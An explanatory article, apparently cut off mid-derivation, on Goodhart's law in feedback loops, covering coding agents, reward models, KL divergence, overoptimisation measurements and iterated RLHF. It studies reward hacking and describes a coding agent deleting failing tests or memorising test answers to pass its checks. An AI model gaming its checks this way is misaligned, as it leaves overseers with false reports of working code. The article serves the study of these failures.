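# Goodhart's law in iterative systems: why a feedback loop needs an external goal, adversary or reference point

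## Goals, proxies and feedback loops

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the measure as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, for whom it is named, was writing about the money supply, but the same problem arises wherever a process repeatedly changes something, scores the result and keeps whatever raised the score. AI companies training models, breeders, and schools that rework their lessons after each year's exam results all work this way. The score can keep rising after the thing it is meant to measure has stopped improving, and people who watch only the score will not notice. The usual remedies add something the process does not control: an independent check on the goal, an adversary that searches for failures, or a fixed reference point for measuring drift.

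### The parts of a loop

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits a program with little supervision. *Best practices*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code, recommends giving the agent a check that returns a pass or a fail. The agent then edits the program, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes.

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. An engineer writes twenty tests, each a sample order with the correct tax, and has an agent edit the code. The goal is whatever the people running the loop want more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, they want every customer to pay the right tax, including customers whose orders nobody thought to test. The proxy is the measured signal that the loop optimises in place of the goal, in this case the number of tests that pass. The agent's edits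 are the proposals, and the acceptance rule is to keep an edit if more tests pass and to stop when all twenty do.

Nothing in that acceptance rule mentions tax. A program that recognised the twenty sample orders and returned twenty memorised answers would satisfy it, and so would deleting the tests that fail. Anthropic's engineers know about the deletion problem. The recipe in Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* is to write the failing test first, save it, and then block the agent from editing test files while it works on the fix. A test that the agent neither wrote nor can rewrite is an external signal: information about the goal that the loop does not produce and cannot alter. It carries that information only for the cases it covers, so the memorised answers would still get through. If the agent writes the program, the tests and the verdict, the loop is closed, meaning that its proposals,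 evidence and scores all come from the system under change. (Control engineers use "closed loop" differently, for any system with feedback.)

In a larger loop that got a good deal of attention in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. As Techstrong reported in *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the agent could change the training code and then train the model for at most five minutes. If the metric improved, the agent saved the change and used the new code as the baseline for its next attempt. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied the same 20 changes to a larger model, and its training sped up by 11%. Because the agent had not used the larger model to choose the changes, this gain is better evidence that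 they help than any number of gains on the small model's own score.

Karpathy also wrote, in a post that Kahn quotes, that a swarm of agents could work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". That may be true, but even when a proxy is easy to evaluate, the goal it stands for is often hard to check.

### What Goodhart said

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. They looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and hence with prices, and made it their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

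Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law's first appearance to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, in the volume from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. By his own account, he meant it as a humorous throwaway line. He had some limited empirical observation behind it but no deeper analysis, so it is more an adage than a formal law. He argues that it should often hold because people whose behaviour a target governs have an incentive to change that behaviour. He adds that authorities who have set a target like to report success, and may look away when others manipulate the figures.

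The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) credits her, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, with restating the law more succinctly and more generally. The extra generality causes trouble, because some measures remain good when they become targets. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections was likewise a good target for people trying to eliminate smallpox. Goodhart's original sentence was about a regularity, meaning a relationship between something the central bank could observe and influence and something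 else it cared about. When the target is itself what people want, there is no such relationship to collapse.

Davies concedes that people can still game a system that aims at the right thing, but his distinction is useful. Taken literally, the popular sentence would rule out all feedback, yet thermostats work. Goodhart's version leaves a question that can be answered in each case, namely what links the proxy to the goal and whether that link still holds under pressure.

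### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four types in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the taxonomy in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

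Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the option with the highest proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for a large positive error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″ in Garrabrant's example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though it isn't as good as it looks.

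Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. For example, height predicts basketball ability reasonably well among ordinary tall people. That relationship did not apply to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, whose height came from a pituitary disorder and who needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to change the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. In an example from a Lancaster University economics text, policy-makers who want slower population growth restrict the sale of wedding rings. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying. Garrabrant's test for this variant is whether the problem disappears when one selects existing cases with a favourable proxy value instead of intervening to create them. For example, towns that already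 sell few rings may well have few births.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, who learns what the proxy is and arranges to score well on it. The French colonial government of Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail. According to the University of Bonn (2023), rats without tails were soon running about the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation, a view that fits Goodhart's own remarks about incentives.

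Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher who alters grades as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the one using the grades to guide decisions, and as adversarial if the teacher works for someone else who is. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and leaves the tax calculation wrong is similarly hard to classify, because whether it counts as the engineer's tool or as a party with its own aims depends partly on how one describes it.

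### Policies, reward models and gold measures

Much of the careful measurement of these effects comes from training language models. Researchers who train a language model by trial and error call it a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

The people training a language model want helpful and accurate replies, and only a person who checks with some care can judge whether a reply is both. Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its loop has the same parts as the coding agent's, but the acceptance rule is softer,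 because a good score makes a kind of reply more probable instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

There are two gaps in this arrangement. The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* grants that human preferences can themselves fail to capture what matters. (A confident wrong answer may please a reader more than a hesitant right one.)

Checking whether a proxy still tracks the goal requires a second measure. A gold measure is more expensive or more trusted than the proxy, and is never itself the target of the optimisation. A panel of careful human judges could serve, but it is expensive to convene at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of the humans. It supplied the labels for training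 a separate proxy reward model, and the researchers could then optimise against the proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked. The limitation is that the "humans" in the experiment are also a model. Proxy divergence occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the goal, or the gold measure that stands in for it, stalls or falls. The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* presents this as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs, with the training reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

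### How far a policy has moved

To compare one training run with another, researchers need a number for optimisation pressure, that is, for how strongly a process has selected on the proxy. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the policy as it now stands and the policy at the start. With q(y) for the new policy's probability of giving reply y, and p(y) for the old one's, the definition is

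KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over all replies y.

To compute the divergence, we sample replies from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If a policy used to answer "yes" and "no" equally often and now answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

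The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. The system generates n replies to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

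The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we rank all the replies the policy might give by proxy score and let u be a reply's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For an ordinary reply, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n replies lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection makes a reply at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning replies, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

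For n = 64, log 64 is about 4.16 and 63/64 is about 0.98, which leaves a divergence of 3.17 nats. If someone draws replies until one falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. So 3.17 nats is the same amount of selection as accepting only replies from a set with a probability of about 1 in 24.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is normally true of a paragraph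 of free text but not of a multiple-choice answer. If no single reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or 8,064δ for n = 64.

Even an exact KL divergence, measured in nats, shows only how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point, not in which direction. OpenAI cautions that "not all nats are equal", because for small amounts of optimisation, best-of-n sampling improves results more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

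### From one choice to many rounds

Best-of-n makes a single choice among 64 candidates, all drawn from the original policy, so the winner is something that policy could have produced anyway. Divergence from the original policy grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats, as OpenAI typically has with reinforcement learning in tasks such as summarisation, would require an n of around 60,000.

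A loop can move just as far from the starting distribution with far fewer samples, because each round starts from the last round's result. For example, a loop can write a three-paragraph reply by drawing 64 versions of the first paragraph, keeping the best, and repeating this for the second and third paragraphs, each time continuing from the text it has kept. Each round adds about 3.17 nats of divergence if repeats are rare, so the total is about 9.5 nats for 192 paragraphs. A single choice among complete replies would need about 37,000 of them to reach the same divergence. The divergences don't add up so simply in training loops that update the policy itself, but those loops also build on their own results. So does evolution, which Manheim and Garrabrant mention as a case where the most likely candidates descend from those that survived the previous generation's selection.

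Each iteration inherits the mistakes of earlier ones. If one of Karpathy's 700 experiments had scored well by luck, the agent would have saved the change, and every later experiment would have built on it. The proposals also drift away from the cases where people first compared the proxy with the goal, and that comparison may have been the only reason to trust the proxy.

Repeated rounds may also change the measure itself. An agent with access to the test files can edit them, some developers retrain the reward model on replies from the policy it was just used to train, and teachers who have seen last year's exam prepare their pupils for this year's. A score of 90 in the tenth round may then mean something different from a 90 in the first, although the two look identical in the loop's own records.

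## When optimising a proxy harms the goal

People who invoke Goodhart's law often confuse the claim that a high proxy score overstates how well an option serves the goal with the claim that selecting harder on the proxy eventually harms the goal. Nearly every imperfect measure overstates, and anyone who expects this can discount for it. Noise alone, however, does not make harder selection harm the goal.

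### Overstatement without harm

Suppose the goal values of the available options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent noise with the same distribution. One option scores 4. Goal and noise have identical distributions, so neither is likelier than the other to account for the score, and on average each supplies half of it. The option's expected goal value is 2. Gao and colleagues prove the general formula in an appendix. With X for the goal, Z for the noise and both averages at zero, it is

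E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 would mean an expected goal value of only 1.

In the equal-variance case, an option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of only 2, so anyone who took the score at face value will be disappointed. But each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected goal value, so the option scoring 4 is a better choice than one scoring 3. Its goal value has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so there is roughly a 1 in 430 chance that it is worse than average. Picking the best of n options by this proxy achieves 71% of the improvement that picking by the goal itself would achieve, whatever n is.

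This is regressional Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Gao and colleagues point out that if it were the only effect, the goal would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments the gold score rose and then fell, so either the noise was not of this well-behaved kind or another effect was involved.

### The tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, still assume that the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, but let the error follow other distributions. They look at the options in the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on by proxy score. How well these options do on the goal depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

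To see why, suppose the goal value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a perfect option (goal value 1) and a worthless one (goal value 0) both score 10, the perfect option's error must be 9 and the worthless one's must be 10. The smaller error is more likely, but what matters is how much more likely it is.

| Distribution of the error | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 | Expected goal as selection tightens |
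|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 times likelier | 13,000 times | about 10⁴³ times | Rises towards 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off at 0.58 |
| Power law, density falling as x^−3.5 | 4.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.04 times | Peaks, then falls back to 0.5 |

If the error is normally distributed, a very high score is strong evidence of a high goal value, because an error large enough to produce that score by itself almost never happens. With power-law error, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is evidence of an enormous error and almost no evidence of a high goal value. Selecting the highest scores then gives goal values close to those of a random draw.

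El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection stops helping, and strong when it does harm. In the power-law case, the goal falls from its peak to the average of unselected options and no lower, which erases the gains from selection. A heavy tail on the error is not enough to cause harm. If the goal also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the error's, the highest scores mostly belong to options that are exceptional, and the proxy becomes more reliable under strong selection.

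For a bounded goal and power-law error, the paper gives a rough guide to how selective one can be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.99 would not justify keeping fewer than the top 14%. Best-of-64 sampling keeps one reply in 64, which would require a correlation of about 0.9999. Few proxies for anything people care about come near that, so it matters a great deal whether the error really has a heavy tail, and correlation over ordinary cases doesn't show whether it does.

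The damage can be unlimited when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse options. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Checking the error's average and variance at every level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

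Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look at this dependence more closely. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error does, the goal keeps rising under selection however the two are correlated. Their heavy-tailed example turns out differently. In it, large errors go with goal values near zero, the lowest possible, and pushing the proxy up drives the goal to that minimum. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the fall faster: doubling the score threshold divides the expected goal by four when the error's tail exponent is 3, and by eight when it is 4. So "heavy tails are dangerous" is too simple a summary. It matters at least as much which options have the large errors. (Heavy tails also weaken a limit on KL divergence as a safeguard, as earlier work that Majka and El-Mhamdi cite has proved.)

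Whether real proxies have such errors is an empirical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce them. They simulated a recommender system whose users grow attached to what they have already seen, and whose designer underestimates how strong this effect is. Across possible settings of the algorithm, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. Yet out of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the designer's measure scored only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the model is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice.

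### A rare answer takes over

Optimising a proxy can cause harm even when the proxy's errors are bounded. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability and a "spurious" score for a feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favour but that has no value in use. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

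| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the average acceptability is 0.743. The reward looks like a decent proxy, since its correlation with acceptability across the model's answers is 0.88. The bad answer has the highest reward of the three, but it is rare enough that someone reading twenty sampled answers would have a two-in-three chance of not seeing it.

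Developers who use RLHF commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original policy. Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from that policy, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the best policy under this objective. Applying this to Gans's numbers gives the following:

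| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Good | Fair | Bad | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
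| 0.002 | 3.90 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Under mild pressure, most of the change is an improvement, because the large reward gap between the good answer and the fair one (0.14) moves probability from fair to good. The bad answer scores only 0.02 higher than the good one and starts 24.5 times rarer. It becomes more likely than the good one when exp(0.02/λ) exceeds 24.5, which means λ below about 0.006. Acceptability is already falling by then, and from λ ≈ 0.008 downwards the model is worse than it was with no training. The average reward rises in every row, so someone watching only the reward would not notice the decline.

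Best-of-n sampling with the same reward has the same problem. A set of 64 samples contains at least one bad answer 73% of the time, and whenever it does, a bad answer gets the highest reward and is selected. The average acceptability of the selected answers is then about 0.54.

Every number in this example lies between 0 and 1, so there is no heavy tail in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. As in their case, though, the options with the highest proxy values have poor goal values and are too rare to affect the correlation measured beforehand. Gans advises keeping λ large when training on an imperfect reward. That works here, but a developer could not tell from the reward data that 0.035 is large enough and 0.005 is not.

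Optimising a proxy can also do harm when the proxy's error is small relative to the rewards at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. Suppose staying at the instrumental goal has a true reward of −1 per step but a proxy reward of M/20. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long stretch in an ordinary state with no reward, so staying gives a higher average proxy reward. An agent that maximises this average therefore stays at the instrumental goal indefinitely, even though the proxy reward for the terminal goal is twenty times higher.

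### Leaving out something people value

In the models so far, the proxy is the goal plus an error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead considers a proxy that is correct about everything it covers but omits part of the goal. The model has four premises.

1. The world has several attributes that people value, and people's utility (a number for how good they find a state of the world) rises with each.
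2. The attributes compete for shared resources. More of any attribute costs more, only states within the budget are feasible, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
3. The proxy covers some of the attributes and omits at least one. It rises with each attribute it covers.
4. An optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. The route does not matter.

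Therefore, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and using that budget on a covered attribute would raise the proxy. So the proxy could not have been at its maximum, which contradicts the fourth premise.

The paper's example is a service that ranks content for its users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy includes only those two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0. Total utility, the sum of the four values, is then 16.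 As the optimiser shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four values equal 5. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers total utility. The process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, so total utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the minimum value of some omitted attribute is low enough. The result depends on a condition that the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Roughly, Compactness means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without reaching a state that is either infeasible or unacceptably bad.

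Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, he uses an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where utility is x + y, resources are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and each attribute has a floor of 0. The proxy covers only happiness, so optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because the floor on beauty stops the process before it can do net damage. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether optimising the proxy does harm in a given case.

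Compactness is too strong because no utility function with a lowest possible value can satisfy it. Optimising a proxy can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth shows that his example works much the same way with a utility function that has such a limit.

This criticism doesn't affect the theorem that omitted attributes end at their floors, because its proof never used Compactness. But the theorem doesn't show that the end state is bad, so Neth adds two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best feasible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had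 done nothing. In Neth's two-attribute example, Actual Balance correctly holds for the world that starts with 3 of each attribute and fails for the one that starts with 2 of each.

People can often judge whether Actual Balance holds without precise measurement. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its members agree that no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance, the condition holds, and optimising the publication count as far as possible will harm the department's goal.

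The results apply only to loops that optimise the proxy "all the way". Neth concedes that they are long-run results, which do not show how soon the harm begins, and a loop that stops early may do only good. The second premise also matters more than it might seem to, because the proof needs every sacrifice of an omitted attribute to free something that can be used to raise the proxy. That is plausible for a ranking service, where everything competes for the same few minutes of a user's attention. It is less plausible for the coding agent that fixes an online shop's tax calculation, because making the shop's pages ugly would not help it pass any tests, and the model gives no reason to expect the agent to do so.

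Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. Optimisation helps again if the optimiser holds the omitted attributes fixed, and it can also help if people keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. With both together, the process converges on the best feasible state. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring the omitted attributes, which people left out because they could not measure them. He prefers to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things get worse, and build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether the goal is going up or down, although even that can be hard to tell when effects arrive late or changes have other causes.

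### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues used a gold-standard reward model in place of human judges, which let them trace in detail how the gold score rose and then fell. The models they studied are old, all from the GPT-3 series, but later work still starts from this study.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the averages well:

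Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually and would return to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results accurately. This makes the formula much more convincing than one fitted after the fact.

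Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since found a scaling law for the amount of data (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

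Results for a single prompt can differ widely from the average. One prompt in the study was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a reply about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge". The gold score rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, so checking a handful of replies by hand could easily give the wrong impression in either direction.

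Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation makes the policy's replies less and less like those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers had seen optimised policies produce very long answers in other experiments. Their explanation is reasonable, but the curves can't confirm it, because heavy-tailed errors, a rare bad answer and an omitted attribute can each make performance on the goal rise and then fall. Distinguishing between these causes would require examining the replies.

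The same pattern occurs outside training against a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports it in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in systems that select among finished outputs.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. With it, reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence from the original policy, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, but Gans's example works the same way. Each value of λ gives a point on a single path from the original policy to the bad answer, and a larger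 λ gives a point nearer the start.

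## What repetition adds to the problem

Gao and colleagues measured their curves in single runs against a fixed reward model, but developers often repeat the process. When they do, errors from one round can carry over into the next, the policy's own replies become the data for retraining the reward model, and shortcuts that passed an earlier check can become examples for later work. Retraining can repair a proxy as well as damage it, so repetition does not always make the problem worse.

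### Retraining the reward model

A reward model becomes unreliable when the policy's replies no longer resemble the ones people judged. Iterated RLHF is meant to fix this by repeating the procedure. After each round of reinforcement learning, the updated policy generates new pairs of replies, people mark the reply they prefer in each, and developers train a new reward model for the next round.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems in which this method has proved effective. It was less clear whether the method cures overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy past the point where the gold score starts to fall. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or 160 million.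 A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and labelled 1,000 new pairs of replies in each of four rounds. The researchers ran all but one configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those distances, provided each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting. Average scores did not capture all of the error. The mismatch between the full distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again at large distances in every round, though fastest in the first.

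The researchers tried training each reward model on the latest 1,000 preference comparisons, on 1,000 drawn from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Pooling everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, the pool held 4,000 comparisons, and more data would probably have helped, as it did for Gao and colleagues, even if the original policy had written every reply. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models trained on only 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. By then, some or all of their data came from policies that had already been optimised.

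When the models were small, averaging the reward models' scores or parameters did no better than using the newest reward model. For models with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooling the data.

In all of these runs the gold model supplied fresh labels each round, and this is probably essential. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested updating the last layer of a reward model on labels that the reward model had itself produced. This did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model.

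Even with outside labels, repair can be slow. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) started with an unwanted bias in the preference data, which RLHF amplified. It then ran iterated RLHF with pooled data, and in each new round GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each of 2,560 new prompts. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and the new data largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then the policy's overall quality was also improving more slowly. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have seen almost no sign that the method could work.

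### Errors that carry over

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by discarding the policy after each round. They kept the preference data and trained the original policy again, this time against the improved reward model. Because this looks wasteful, they also tried continuing from the latest policy, and starting from a point between the latest policy and the one it was trained from.

When the researchers continued from the latest policy each round, it overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they instead reset the policy each round and sampled the data the same way, the results kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After prolonged optimisation a policy gives nearly the same reply every time, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to choose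 between, and a better reward model can do little to improve it.

Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Resetting, however, discards anything good the policy had learned and limits how far training can go. The researchers think the intermediate method might catch up given more rounds or larger reward models. But their evidence suggests that improving the measure does not undo the harm an earlier version caused.

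*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar loop in a commercial chatbot for social conversation, which its developers improved version by version. They used a reward model to predict how often people would prefer each new version to the one before, then measured people's actual preferences. The predictions ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%, while the human figures ranged from 50.2% to 52.5%. The reward model therefore overstated the gain every time, and adding up its predictions over many versions would badly inflate the total. One version, V12, was worse than its predecessor, which the developers blame on overfitting to the reward model. They could tell because they also tested new versions on users. If they had kept V12 because of its predicted gain, they would have built the next version from it.

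### How a policy shapes its own reward model

Retraining can also go wrong when every label is correct. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) trace this to ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy as if the reward model were fixed. It doesn't account for the fact that the replies it makes more likely will become training data for the next reward model.

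Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's training objective, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the parameters that retraining arrives at when policy θ supplies the data. After retraining, the policy's score is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, the effect of changing the policy while the reward model stays fixed. The remaining product, the steering term, is the effect a policy change has on the policy's score by changing the data and therefore the reward model retrained on it.

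To calculate dφ*/dθ, let L(θ, φ) be the reward model's training loss. Retraining ends where the loss is flat in φ, so ∂L/∂φ = 0. If θ changes slightly, φ has to change too in order to keep the loss flat, which gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

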